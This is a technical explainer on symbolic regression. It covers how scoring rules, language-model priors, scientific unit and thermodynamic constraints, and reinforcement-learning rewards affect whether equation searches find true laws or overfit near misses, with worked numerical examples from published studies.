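One way to handle xˣ is to give familiar combinations of operators a higher prior. A prior that only counts operators cannot distinguish sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) from sin(x₀) + sin(x₁), although the second is far more common in physics. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, therefore trained a simple language model on 161 scientific equations, 120 from physics textbooks and 41 from Wikipedia. The model estimates the probability of each symbol given the operator above it in the tree.

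One test compared six selection rules on five known functions, with noise at half the standard deviation of y and every formula up to eight nodes as a candidate. Choosing by likelihood alone never put the true function in the top two. The description length with its ordinary penalty per node always found √x, and did better than the other rules on the straight line 1.57 + 2.43x and on 1.3 + 0.13√x. The language model often ranked √x third, frequently behind x raised to a fitted power, probably because powers are more common than square roots in the 161 equations. For 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a shape common in science, the true function ranked first with fewer data points when the language model was used.

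On the supernova data, replacing the penalty per node with the language model removed xˣ from the top four and moved the Friedmann equation up to fourth. That equation was not among the 161, so its rise was not simply due to memorization. But the language model also ranks some equivalent expressions differently for no good reason. It makes x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ about 1.5 times as plausible as x(2x + 1/x) × θ₀, although replacing θ₀ with 1/θ₀ turns one into the other.

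A search could also exploit how the model scores combinations it has never seen. The model falls back on how common the parts are, so a strange formula made of familiar pieces can receive a high probability. Bartlett and colleagues suggest this may be why two of the rules that used the language model still ranked an unappealing equation first. Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, add that such a prior can discourage reasonable formulas of a kind missing from the collection. This is a serious drawback for a program meant to find new laws.

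### When the noise model is wrong

The usual score assumes that each measurement has independent Gaussian noise of the same size. Suppose that 90 of 100 points have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other ten have noise with a standard deviation of 5. The average variance is 3.4, and a program that assumes equal noise treats every point as if it had that variance. If a useless term affects only the ten noisy points, as a steep exponential might at one end of the range, the chance that it improves the fit by more than the BIC penalty rises from 3% to 43%. If the user knows the noise at each point, dividing each squared error by that point's variance solves the problem. If the user doesn't, Reuter and de Franca suggest fitting a second function that predicts the variance.

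Correlated errors have a similar effect. If each of 100 measurements appears ten times in a dataset, the program treats them as 1,000 separate points. Chance improvements in fit become ten times as large, but the penalty for a constant rises only from 2.3 to 3.5 nats, so about 41% of useless constants pass. Exact copies are easy to remove, but measurements that share a calibration error are partial copies and harder to recognise. In their cosmology study, Bartlett and colleagues allowed for shared errors among the supernovae but treated the 32 galaxy measurements as independent for simplicity.

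Noise in the inputs can make the true law fit worse than a wrong equation, however many points there are. Suppose the law is y = x, the true x has a standard deviation of 2, and the recorded x has an error of 1. The best straight line through the recorded data is y = 0.8x. If y is recorded exactly, this line fits 100 points better than the law does by about 11 nats, and the gap grows with every new point. Reuter and de Franca describe a corrected likelihood that uses the slope of each formula to allow for errors in x. It takes much more computing time, and they found only one study that had used it in symbolic regression.

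### Several peaks

The Laplace approximation describes the likelihood around one peak, but many formulas have several. In the formula a sin(bx + c) with a > 0, adding 2π to c gives the same function. If the prior allows c to range over ten full turns, there are ten equal peaks, and an approximation around one of them misses nine tenths of the marginal likelihood. This lowers the formula's estimated log marginal likelihood by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, which equals the BIC penalty for one constant at 100 data points. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a model whose prediction is sin(w). As they widen the allowed range of w, the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling.

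An optimiser can also stop at the wrong peak. In their exhaustive search, Bartlett and colleagues fit each formula from up to 30 random starting points and stop early once five runs agree closely with the best result so far. This makes the program more likely to find the highest peak, but it does not add the other peaks to the total.

Sampling methods can cover several peaks. Sequential Monte Carlo starts with many sets of constants and gradually increases the weight of the data, copying the sets that fit well and slightly changing the copies. Reuter and de Franca describe a comparison by Leser and colleagues in which this method handled several peaks better than the Laplace approximation, though it had trouble when the peaks were narrow and far apart. It was also slower, which matters when a search must score thousands of formulas.

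### Redundant constants

Redundant constants can make a score that includes the Fisher information improve without limit. In the earlier example θ₁θ₂x, doubling one constant and halving the other leaves the formula's output unchanged, so the likelihood has no curvature in that direction and det I = 0. The Laplace formula then adds −½ log 0, which is infinite, and a formula with a useless constant gets the best possible score. In practice, rounding errors usually make the computed determinant a tiny number instead of zero. A determinant of 10⁻¹² adds 13.8 nats, more than the best of 10,000 useless terms would gain by fitting noise.

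The description length of Bartlett and colleagues treats each constant separately, so it does not use the determinant, but it can also be exploited. The penalty for each constant, log(|θ|√I), becomes negative when θ is close to zero and has no lower limit. In the formula θ₁ + θ₂ + x, only the sum of the constants matters, so an optimiser could reduce the description length without limit by moving θ₁ toward zero and adjusting θ₂ to keep the sum fixed.

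Their program has two guards against this. Before fitting, it simplifies many formulas whose constants always appear together, for example replacing θ₁ + θ₂ + x with θ₁ + x. After fitting, if a constant is smaller than its rounding interval Δ, the program sets it to zero, recalculates the fit and counts one constant fewer. Bartlett and colleagues write that this generally has little effect on the description length. However, Δ is about 3.5 times the margin of error, so a constant just below the limit may truly differ from zero. Setting it to zero can worsen the fit by up to 6 nats, which at 100 data points is equivalent to losing a term that cuts the squared error by 11%.

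BIC avoids the infinity because it leaves out the Fisher information, but it errs in the opposite direction by applying the full penalty to a redundant constant. Algebraic simplification helps, though no simplifier recognises every equivalent form. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* notes that its program treats θ₀(1 + θ₁) and θ₀ + θ₁ as different expressions, although both are constants. If every written form has the same prior probability, a function with fifty forms gets fifty times the prior weight of a function with one.

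### Fractional Bayes factors

BIC also leaves out the prior on the constants. Including it is difficult because nobody has meaningful expectations about the constants in millions of machine-generated formulas. A common choice is a uniform prior, which makes all values in some range equally likely. But widening that range from 10 to 1,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by ln 100 = 4.6 nats per constant, even though no prediction changes. With an unlimited range, the marginal likelihood is undefined. In their study of priors, Bartlett and colleagues criticise the BIC-based score for hiding the problem of choosing a prior instead of solving it.

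The fractional Bayes factor, which the statistician Anthony O'Hagan introduced in 1995, uses a small part of the information in the data to build the prior. It raises the likelihood to a power b between 0 and 1 and divides:

q = ∫ p(D|m, θ) p(θ|m) dθ / ∫ p(D|m, θ)ᵇ p(θ|m) dθ.

The arbitrary height of a uniform prior appears in both integrals and cancels. Under the Laplace approximation, the Fisher information cancels too, which leaves

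log q ≈ (1 − b) log p(D|m, θ̂) + (k/2) log b.

A redundant constant can therefore no longer produce an infinite score. However, the score also stops penalizing digits, so a constant tuned to hundreds of decimal places gets the same penalty as one that needs two. Bartlett and colleagues mention this as a possible drawback.

The usual choice is b = 1/√N, which makes the penalty ¼ log N per constant, half the BIC penalty. At 100 points, a constant needs to improve the log-likelihood by only 1.3 nats to offset this penalty, and about 11% of useless constants do so by chance. In the tests on known functions, the two rules that combined fractional Bayes factors with the language model never selected the straight line, even with about 10,000 points. The weaker penalty may be part of the reason, though the language model also affected the ranking.

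*Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* used the same score in a sequential Monte Carlo search over whole formulas. The program starts with 2,000 random formulas and increases the influence of the score in steps. At each step it copies good formulas and proposes changes to the copies, sometimes accepting a change that lowers the score. It overfitted on five of the twelve Feynman equations mentioned earlier, while genetic programming overfitted on almost all of them. Each dataset had 500 training points and 10% noise.

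The score itself explains only a small part of this improvement, since ordinary genetic programming did only modestly better with it than with mean squared error. The developers think that the gradual increase and the occasional acceptance of worse formulas account for most of the rest, but they did not test these separately. Some remaining overfitting is to be expected. With 500 points, about 7% of useless constants still improve the score, and because the program gave every structure the same prior probability, the score did not correct for the number of formulas tried.

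### Marginal likelihood and prediction

Lotfi and colleagues argue that even an exactly computed marginal likelihood can select a model that predicts worse. They write it as a sum over the data points in order:

log p(D|m) = log p(D₁|m) + log p(D₂|D₁, m) + … .

Each term in the log marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts one point after learning from the earlier ones. The first terms depend mostly on the prior on the constants, and the last ones resemble a test on new data, but all count equally. Suppose model A outscores model B by 1 nat on each of the first ten points, and B outscores A by 0.05 nats on each later point. After 100 points, A is still ahead by 5.5 nats, although B now makes better predictions. B takes the lead only after 210 points.

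A search can also overfit the marginal likelihood. Averaging over constants protects against overfitting only for constants that the score treats as unknown. If a program can write numbers such as 2.718 directly into a structure, it can turn a formula with ten fitted constants into a structure with none left to average over, whose marginal likelihood equals its best likelihood. Only the structure prior can penalize those digits, and a uniform prior does not. Lotfi and colleagues warn more generally that widening a search to find a higher marginal likelihood can easily lead to overfitting.

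Their experiments used neural networks and other flexible models, and some evidence suggests that the two goals agree better for equations. In the study by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, the formula with the shortest description predicted new points almost as well as possible, except near the noise limit and with small samples. But the new points came from the same range as the training data, and the main tests used laws drawn from the program's own prior.

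The disagreement also depends on what the user wants. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood is well suited to comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit. General relativity does well in that comparison because it allows few other orbits. Finding the law behind a dataset is closer to this problem than to choosing the best predictor. But a newly generated formula, unlike general relativity, makes no definite prediction before anyone sees the data. Its constants have no meaningful prior, so the first terms of the sum are largely arbitrary.

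As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the first terms and use the sum of the later ones, which they call the conditional marginal likelihood. This reduces the influence of the prior on the constants, as fractional Bayes factors do. It does not prevent overfitting, because a search that maximises the later terms is still fitting the points they cover.

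## Scientific constraints as part of the score

Scientists often know something about a law before they find it, such as its units or its value at zero, and a search can use this knowledge to avoid formulas that fit by accident. In the earlier pool of a thousand wrong formulas, about six had a lower error than the law by luck. If a rule that the law obeys excludes nine tenths of the wrong formulas, regardless of how well they fit, fewer than one of those six remains on average.

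Several kinds of scientific knowledge can constrain an equation. Its two sides must have the same units. A formula may have to match a known limit, such as no gas on a surface at zero pressure, or have a particular shape, such as never falling as the pressure rises. Symmetry can require that the force between two bodies depend on the distance between them and not on where they are. Established theory can link several equations, as when a chemical reaction removes one substance at the same rate as it produces another. *SysBio-SR* (2026) describes an early system, AI Feynman, that combined unit checks with symmetry tests, and a recent one, SISR, that uses the same rate law in the equation for every substance a reaction affects.

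### A pendulum and a unit check

Suppose a student times pendulums between 0.8 and 1.2 metres long. For small swings, the law is T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the period, L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Over this range, the formula T = 1 + L, with L in metres and T in seconds, stays within about 6 milliseconds of the law, and its R² is 0.999. With 100 timings, each off by about 0.02 seconds, the law's better fit shortens the description length by about 2 nats on average, but its larger expression tree adds more than 7 nats. A search that minimises description length would usually select 1 + L.

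A unit check rejects 1 + L without using the data. The program gives each input a list of exponents, one per basic unit, and works up the expression tree. Multiplication adds the exponents, division subtracts them and a square root halves them. Addition requires both terms to have the same exponents, and functions such as the sine and the logarithm require a pure number as input. In the pendulum law, L/g has units of seconds squared, so its square root is in seconds. The wrong formula fails the check because it adds a pure number to a length and equates the result with a time. It also fails outside the range of the data, predicting a period of 5 seconds for a 4-metre pendulum when the actual period is 4.0 seconds.

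### Constants that absorb units

The unit check is weaker if the program can fit constants with unknown units, as it often must when nobody knows the law. In *Unit-Aware Genetic Programming for the Development of Empirical Equations*, Reuter, Martinek and colleagues (2024) give each such constant a "joker" unit that matches anything. The incorrect pendulum formula T = a + bL then passes, because a can be in seconds and b in seconds per metre. In a similar example from PySR's *Toy Examples with Code*, the program accepts a formula for gravitational force that multiplies one mass by a fitted constant and ignores the other mass and the distance. Users can restrict PySR to dimensionless constants, but then they have to supply constants such as G as inputs.

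Rejecting formulas with inconsistent units can push a search towards formulas with more constants. Reuter and colleagues found this with measurements of a gas mixture's pressure. Without a unit check, typically more than 80% of the formulas on the Pareto front had inconsistent units. When the program discarded such formulas as soon as it created them, the formulas left on the front had significantly more constants.

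Automatic repair, which inserted a constant wherever units did not match, worked less well. On the ideal gas law with 10% noise, it found the exact form in 8 of 31 runs, while the same program without a unit check found it in all 31. Reuter and colleagues prefer to treat the number of unit violations as a separate objective alongside error and length, so that the user can see how much accuracy is lost by keeping units consistent.

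### Rejection and penalties

A hard constraint rejects any formula that breaks the rule, while a soft constraint keeps the formula in the search but worsens its score. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + NMSE) minus a penalty for each violation. On noisy data, the true law scores 0.90, and a formula that breaks one rule scores 0.95 before the penalty. A penalty of 0.02 leaves the wrong formula ahead at 0.93, but a penalty of 0.1 lowers it to 0.85, below the true law.

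Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists "constraint penalty ignoring" as a failure. It recommends making the penalty much larger and, if the problem continues, stating in the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score. This instruction may change what the language model proposes, but it does not change the score.

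In the example, any penalty above 0.05 would keep the law ranked above the formula that breaks the rule, but a user cannot know that figure in advance. A penalty of 1 is always enough for this score, because the fit contributes at most 1. Unlike outright rejection, this penalty leaves formulas that break the rule ranked against each other, so the search can pass through them on its way to a valid one.

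When the loss is mean squared error, the unit chosen for y can decide whether a fixed penalty for inconsistent units is large enough. PySR by default adds 1,000 to the loss of a formula with inconsistent units. Suppose y is a pressure in pascals, and the root-mean-square error is 1,000 for the correct law and 900 for an inconsistent formula. Their mean squared errors are 1,000,000 and 810,000, so the inconsistent formula wins even after the penalty raises its loss to 811,000. In kilopascals, the mean squared errors are 1 and 0.81, and the same penalty raises the inconsistent formula's loss to 1,000.81, so the correct law wins.

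### Thermodynamic rules for adsorption

Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, tested soft constraints on historical measurements of adsorption, the binding of gas molecules to a surface. Each candidate formula gives the amount adsorbed as a function of pressure, p. Thermodynamics requires that this amount go to zero as p does, have a finite slope at zero pressure and never fall as p rises. The researchers checked each candidate with SymPy, a program that does algebra and calculus on symbols, so the checks did not depend on where the data points lay.

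Rejecting every formula that broke a rule severely hindered the search, because it removed the steps between good formulas and better ones. Fox and colleagues therefore used penalties instead. In PySR, each broken rule multiplied the error by a factor. In the Bayesian machine scientist, a formula that broke the zero-pressure or slope rule had a lower prior probability. The table shows the share of generated formulas that obeyed each rule, first without and then with the penalties.

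| Data | Bayesian: zero at zero pressure | Bayesian: finite slope | PySR: zero at zero pressure | PySR: finite slope | PySR: never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen on mica | 37% → 72% | 67% → 73% | 2.2% → 10% | 33% → 41% | 46% → 59% |
| Methane on mica | 33% → 59% | 51% → 59% | 4.1% → 5.7% | 48% → 54% | 61% → 62% |
| Isobutane in silicalite | 24% → 36% | 46% → 36% | 3.4% → 5.5% | 65% → 56% | 68% → 58% |
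| Nitrogen on a catalyst | 16% → 85% | 92% → 92% | 6.2% → 4.7% | 35% → 30% | 79% → 81% |

The accepted law for the nitrogen–mica data is the Langmuir equation, c₁p/(c₂ + p). The Bayesian program found it with or without the rules, and PySR found it only with them. On the methane data, PySR also produced a more accurate formula with an extra constant in the numerator, of the form (c₁p + c₃)/(c₂ + p). This form includes the Langmuir equation as a special case but predicts gas on the surface at zero pressure. The penalty was too small to offset the better fit. Multiplying the error by 1.5, for example, still leaves the invalid formula with the better score if its error is less than two thirds of the law's, and multiplying an error of zero has no effect.

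Fox and colleagues conclude that scientific constraints work better in a Bayesian prior than as a multiplier on the error. Even with the constraints in the prior, the share of isobutane formulas with a finite slope fell. The symbolic checks also made the searches about ten times slower.

### Units and symmetry built into the search

A program doesn't need to penalize inconsistent units if it never creates formulas that have them. Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) took this approach with reinforcement learning in *Physical Symbolic Optimization*, and Bruneton (2025) took it with genetic programming in *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints*. In Bruneton's program, QDSR, the initial formulas have consistent units, crossover exchanges only pieces with the same units, and mutations must preserve units.

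QDSR also keeps a varied population. It sorts formulas into a grid by length and by the number of constants, functions and variable occurrences, and keeps the best-fitting formula in each cell. A short formula therefore competes only with similar ones, which helps stop one early success from taking over the population.

Bruneton also added ready-made combinations of inputs to the list of symbols, including dimensionless ratios and squared distances. A squared distance stays the same when both bodies move together, so it has the right symmetry built in. For Newton's law of gravity with separate coordinates for each body, the program found the equation in all ten runs with these combinations but never without them, even with unit checks.

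On 117 physics equations with noise-free data, QDSR's exact recovery rate was 74.2% with the grid alone, 85.1% with unit checks added, and 91.6% with the extra combinations added too. PySR's rate was 65.8%, but it ran for at most 30 minutes per equation, while QDSR ran for up to six hours. With 10% noise, QDSR's rate was 79.4%, but it decided when to stop by refitting its best candidates to the noise-free data, which would not be available with real measurements.

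Consistent units did not prevent every exploit of the score. Some returned equations contained an extra term such as 1 − tanh(Ax) with A around 1,000, which a computer cannot distinguish from zero at the data points. For other targets, the search stopped at an approximation that matched the data almost to the limit of numerical precision. One such target was 1/(exp(ħω/kT) − 1), which gives the average number of energy quanta in an oscillator. The program recovered it in four of five runs with unit checks alone, but in only three of ten with the extra combinations. The number of runs is small, but the extra combinations may also make it easier to construct a near-perfect approximation.

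### Fixed unit rules around a language model

A language model can suggest physically sensible variables and operators, but it can also give a plausible justification for a formula whose units do not match. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, therefore separate suggesting from checking in their system, LLM-PySR. The language model, GPT-5.1, proposes variables, operators, combinations of inputs and a maximum depth for the expression tree. It may explain why a combination has valid units, but the system checks validity using fixed rules for combining units. When the user supplies units, the system also passes them to PySR as constraints. PySR then generates and fits the equations, and numerical thresholds determine which ones count as successes in the next round.

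Xie and colleagues compared this arrangement with others on 74 physics equations. LLM-PySR's predictions were within 10% of the true value for 95.8% of test points on average, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% when the language model wrote the equation structures itself. When the model chose which of PySR's equations to keep, the figure was 95.2%, so most of the benefit came from letting it guide the search. The experiment varied the language model's role but not the unit rules, so it does not show how much those rules contributed. It also measured prediction accuracy, not exact recovery of the equations.

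Their application to batteries shows how little a unit check may exclude when constants can have any units. From early changes in the discharge curve, x, in ampere-hours, LLM-PySR found

log₁₀(cycle life) = 9.535x + 4.475|x + 0.0411| + 3.208.

The equation's R² was 0.83 on 40 test cells. Its left side is a pure number, so the constants 9.535 and 4.475 must have units of one over ampere-hours. If constants can take any unit, a quadratic or an exponential in x would pass the same unit check.

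### False rules and obstructed searches

A false hard constraint excludes the correct law no matter how much data there is. For nitrogen on the catalyst, the accepted law is the BET equation, which rises to infinity as the pressure approaches the point where the gas liquefies. The formula does not apply beyond that point, so it breaks the rule that adsorption never falls as pressure rises, at any positive pressure. Neither program found the BET equation with or without the penalties, so the rule cannot fully explain their failure. Fox and colleagues recommend checking each rule only over the range where it should hold.

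If a language model leaves out an operator that the law needs, the search cannot find the law in that round. Xie and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "pruning bias".

Penalties that grow during the search can reduce both the harm from a false rule and the obstruction from a strictly enforced one. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate formulas and a fixed program to check them against scientific rules. At first, breaking a rule barely lowers a formula's score. With the published settings, the best-fitting invalid formula halfway through the search still outranks valid formulas whose fit is in roughly the lower three quarters of the range. After about 80% of the search, every invalid formula ranks below every valid one.

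On bacterial growth data, this schedule gave an NMSE of 0.00132 within the training range and 0.00159 outside it. Discarding invalid formulas from the start gave about the same error within the range, 0.00128, but raised the error outside it to 0.298. So a formula can obey the rules and fit the data but still extrapolate badly. Xiao and colleagues also gave the program false rules, which put the best temperature for growth at 15°C instead of 37°C and the best pH at 4 instead of 7. The results were about as good as with no rules. However, this was a single dataset, and a false rule enforced throughout could do more damage.

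A formula can also satisfy a rule trivially, as f(p) = 0 satisfies all three in the adsorption study. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, points out more generally that a function that ignores a variable satisfies both "never falls" and "never rises" for it. At best fit, requiring either rule can therefore never reduce accuracy more than leaving the variable out. If other inputs carry the same information, even a false rule reduces accuracy only a little. In Kriuk's wildfire data, analysed with decision trees rather than equations, the same weather rules lowered an accuracy score by 0.047 when the model's inputs included each fire's location and by 0.347 when they did not. A small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rule is true.

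### Using the same knowledge twice

A rule used in the search cannot also serve as an independent test of the result. Suppose the true law always passes a check, and one in ten equally well-fitting wrong formulas also passes. If the search ignored the rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the returned formula is right by ten, but if the search could return only formulas that pass, it adds nothing. The rule has still helped by removing wrong formulas, but a scientist who also cites it as confirmation counts it twice. The problem is worse if the rules come partly from the training data, as when Xiao and colleagues had experts choose rules with the help of patterns in the training set.

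In *Shared Symbolic Backbones for Physically Consistent Multi-Output Symbolic Regression*, Rodriguez (2026) proposes running the search three times to separate what the data support from what the user imposed. The first run uses no prior knowledge, the second starts with the expected structure but may discard it, and the third must keep that structure and fits only its constants. Rodriguez calls success in the third run alone "nearly uninformative", because it shows only that the assumed form can fit. If the first run finds the same structure, the data support it without help. If the first run misses the structure but the second keeps it, the data support it but the search could not find it unaided. Where three runs are impractical, a scientist can leave one known rule out of the score and use it to check the final equation.

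## What the reward teaches a reinforcement learning search

Genetic programming uses a score to choose among formulas it has already built. Reinforcement learning also uses the score as a reward to train the policy network that writes the formulas. If the reward favours a certain kind of wrong formula, the network learns to write more of that kind, so one flaw in the reward affects every later batch.

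### Deep symbolic regression step by step

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, introduced the method from which a family of later systems grew. For each dataset, their program, DSR, trains a new recurrent network, a type that processes a sequence one item at a time. Every round of training has the same five steps:

1. The network writes a batch of equations, one symbol at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every allowed symbol, and the program draws one at random. The network's input is the operator directly above the new position in the expression tree and, if there is one, the symbol already beside it.
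2. Before each draw, the program sets the probability of forbidden symbols to zero. Equations must have 4 to 30 symbols, for example, and cannot contain log(exp(x)) or a cosine inside a sine.
3. An optimiser such as BFGS fits the constants.
4. Each equation receives the reward 1/(1 + NRMSE), where NRMSE is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of y.
5. The program adjusts the network so that equations with high rewards become more probable.

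The usual method for the last step is a policy gradient, which raises the average reward of everything the network writes. But the user keeps only the best equation, so the average matters little. Petersen and colleagues therefore use a "risk-seeking" update, which learns only from the best fraction ε of each batch, such as the top 5%. It moves the network's weights in the direction

(1/εN) Σ (R(τ) − R_ε) ∇log p(τ).

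Here N is the number of equations in the batch, R(τ) is the reward of equation τ, and p(τ) is the probability that the network generates it. The gradient ∇log p(τ) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. R_ε is the reward at the cut-off. The sum includes only equations at or above it, so the network can keep generating poor formulas without penalty. A small bonus for entropy, a measure of variety, makes the network less likely to converge on one equation too early.

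The original tests used twelve standard targets, with 100 runs per target and two million equations per run. DSR recovered the exact equation in 83.6% of runs, compared with 73.9% for the commercial program Eureqa and 60.1% for a standard genetic programming system. The same network trained with an ordinary policy gradient recovered it in 46.7%. The gap between the two training methods was largest for x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, which the risk-seeking version found in every run and the ordinary one in 1%. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The targets were short, the data had no noise, and Petersen and colleagues had tuned the settings on two of the twelve targets.

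For the target √x, the ordinary policy gradient ended with a higher average reward but a worse best equation than the version that learns only from the highest-reward equations in each batch. The policy described earlier, which always writes a near miss, has the same problem. Learning only from the top equations largely removes it, but the search then depends on how well the reward separates the best equations from each other.

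### How near misses crowd out the law

The reward 1/(1 + NRMSE) differs little between a close approximation and the exact law. A constant formula has an NRMSE of 1 and receives a reward of 0.5. Reducing the NRMSE to 0.1 raises the reward to 0.909, and reducing it to 0.01 raises the reward to 0.990. The exact law receives 1, so going from an NRMSE of 0.01 to the exact law adds only 2% of the possible gain over a constant. The polynomial that approximates two sines between −1 and 1 receives about 0.999. With NMSE in place of NRMSE, as in the version of the reward given earlier, the difference is even smaller, and an equation with an NRMSE of 0.01 receives 0.9999.

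Suppose a batch of 1,000 equations contains the law once, along with 40 different polynomials with an NRMSE of about 0.01, and the cut-off for the top 5% is 0.980. In the risk-seeking update, the law has a weight of 0.020 and each polynomial 0.010. The polynomials' combined weight is 0.40, twenty times the law's. Because they share many pieces, the update also makes powers and sums more probable throughout the network's output, and other operators less probable. If the law contains two sines, and the probability of choosing a sine at each of those positions falls from 10% to 3%, the law would appear about once in eleven batches instead of once per batch.

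The cut-off limits this effect if the near misses are all the same formula. Once copies of that formula fill the top 5%, the cut-off equals their reward, so their weight is zero and only a better equation can change the network. The cut-off does not limit the effect in this way when the near misses have slightly different rewards.

The entropy bonus preserves variety but does not favour the law much either. Hayes and colleagues show that maximising the average reward plus the entropy pushes the network towards writing each equation with probability proportional to e^R, where R is its reward. A law with a reward of 1 would then appear only 1% more often than a near miss with a reward of 0.990. If the entropy bonus is given a smaller weight of 0.005, the probability is instead proportional to e^(R/0.005), and the law appears about seven times as often as that near miss. But it appears only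 1.2 times as often as a near miss with a reward of 0.999, and if there are a hundred of those, the law makes up about 1% of the network's output. This calculation applies to training on the average reward, not to the risk-seeking update.

### Rewarding only a complete match

A near miss could instead earn no reward. EGRL-SR, the program in *Beyond Error-Based Optimization*, gives an equation a reward of 1 if it is accurate to within a preset tolerance at every data point, and 0 otherwise. A search would learn almost nothing from this reward alone, because nearly every attempt would earn 0.

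EGRL-SR uses hindsight experience replay to learn from failed attempts. Suppose the target is x² + sin(x) and the program builds x² + x. The program stores this failed attempt as a success for the target x² + x, and the network learns which operations turn given inputs into given outputs. To make this possible, EGRL-SR places operands before operators, so that it can compute the values of an unfinished formula after each step and compare them with the values it needs.

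The program also divides the search into eight directions, each with its own network. The directions differ in how many functions, such as sine or log, a formula contains, how deeply those functions are nested, and how long the expressions inside them are. This prevents one successful type of formula from taking over the search.

The researchers tested these choices on eight targets of similar length in an ablation, replacing or removing one part at a time. The table shows how often each version recovered the exact equation across twelve runs per target. The error-based reward was 1/(1 + NRMSE).

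| Target | All-points reward | Error-based reward | Error-based, no hindsight replay | All-points, random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| sin(x²) + x + 1/3 | 100% | 83% | 8% | 75% |
| sin((x − 1)²) + x² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| log(x⁵ + 2x³ + x) | 100% | 83% | 58% | 0% |
| sin(x²)cos(x) − 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| sin(x³)cos(x³) − 1 | 100% | 67% | 42% | 25% |
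| sin(x² + 1)cos(x²) + x | 100% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| x^(1/5) | 83% | 50% | 8% | 0% |

With the error-based reward, successes fell from 94 to 74 out of 96 runs. Recovery fell from 100% to 33% on one target but did not change on three others. The researchers suggest that the directions containing those three have few wrong equations with low error. A drop from 100% to 83% is a difference of only two runs out of twelve and could be chance.

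Random exploration reduced the number of successes more, to 33. On these targets, making the program try different structures mattered more than the shape of the reward. The table has no version that uses the all-points reward without hindsight replay, so the experiment tests the reward only as part of a system designed around it.

EGRL-SR has no symbol for a fitted constant, so it builds constants from variables and operators. For example, it might write 1/3 as x/(x + x + x). The researchers acknowledge that this makes laws with complicated constants hard to find. It also removes many of the near misses that are a problem in other programs, since a wrong structure often needs finely tuned constants to fit the data closely. In a program that fits constants, an error-based reward might do more harm than it did here, but more imitations might also pass the all-points test.

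Noise is a problem for any all-points reward, because even the correct law doesn't match noisy measurements exactly. If the tolerance is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the law matches all of 20 points in only 39% of datasets. A tolerance of three standard deviations raises the pass rate to 95%, but with 1,000 points the rate falls to 7%, and the tolerance has to be about four standard deviations to bring it back above 90%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, that tolerance is 0.04. Between −1 and 1, the polynomial imitation of two sines differs from the law by much less than 0.04, so the polynomial and the law would usually both pass and earn the same reward.

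Even so, EGRL-SR recovered more equations than the methods it was compared with at every noise level tested, up to 10%. Hindsight replay may be the reason. The program computes the outputs of its own formulas exactly, so the examples it relabels as successes contain no noise.

### A reward that charges for length

Petersen and colleagues allowed for overfitting in their noise tests by counting a run as successful if the right equation appeared anywhere on the final Pareto front, even if another equation had the highest reward.

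Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients*, changed the reward itself. Their program, CADSR, uses a version of BIC,

k log S − 2 log p,

where S is the number of data points, p is the likelihood, and k is the number of nodes plus the number of constants, so a constant counts twice.

This penalty is much heavier than that of ordinary BIC, because the likelihood uses the variance of y in place of the noise variance. Apart from a fixed amount, the score equals k log S + S × NMSE. With 1,000 points, an extra node improves the score only if it lowers the NMSE by more than 0.69 percentage points, and an extra constant only if it lowers it by more than 1.4. If the noise is 10% of the standard deviation of y, a useless constant lowers the NMSE by only about 0.001 percentage points on average, so the program will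 almost never accept one. But a formula ten nodes shorter than an exact law outranks the law if its NMSE is below 6.9%. With 10,000 points this threshold falls to 0.92%, so more data reduces the problem, unlike with the reward of Shojaee and colleagues.

The results are consistent with this arithmetic. On 119 physics equations with noise-free data, CADSR recovered 41.6% with the BIC reward and 43.4% with the reward 1/(1 + NRMSE). With 10% noise, it recovered 30.9% with the BIC reward and 14.7% with the other. Bastiani and colleagues also tested CADSR with the reward of Shojaee and colleagues, using the recommended λ of 0.1, and it recovered 36.8% without noise and 11.2% with it. On a wider set of 133 problems, noise lowered the recovery rates of some other methods much more than CADSR's. AI Feynman's rate fell from 61.8% to 0.9%, while CADSR's fell from 41.8% to 29.3%.

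BIC values are unbounded, so one extreme equation could dominate an update. The usual solution is to map the values into a fixed range with a function such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), but this can create ties because computers store numbers with limited precision. In double precision, the function gives exactly 1 for both z = 40 and z = 50. If every equation in the top 5% has the same stored reward, R(τ) − R_ε is zero for all of them, and the network learns nothing from the batch. Bastiani and colleagues call this problem a "tail barrier". Only the entropy bonus still changes the network, and the search starts to wander. The original reward can have the same problem, since an NRMSE of 10⁻⁸ also gives a reward of exactly 1 in single precision.

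CADSR avoids the barrier by using ranks. In a batch of 1,000 it keeps the best 50 and gives them weights in proportion to 1, 0.98, 0.96 and so on down to 0.02. The weights are never all zero, however close the scores are. Bastiani and colleagues combined this with limits on how far each update can change the network. Returning to the standard risk-seeking update lowered recovery from 41.6% to 37.2% on data without noise, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the ranks.

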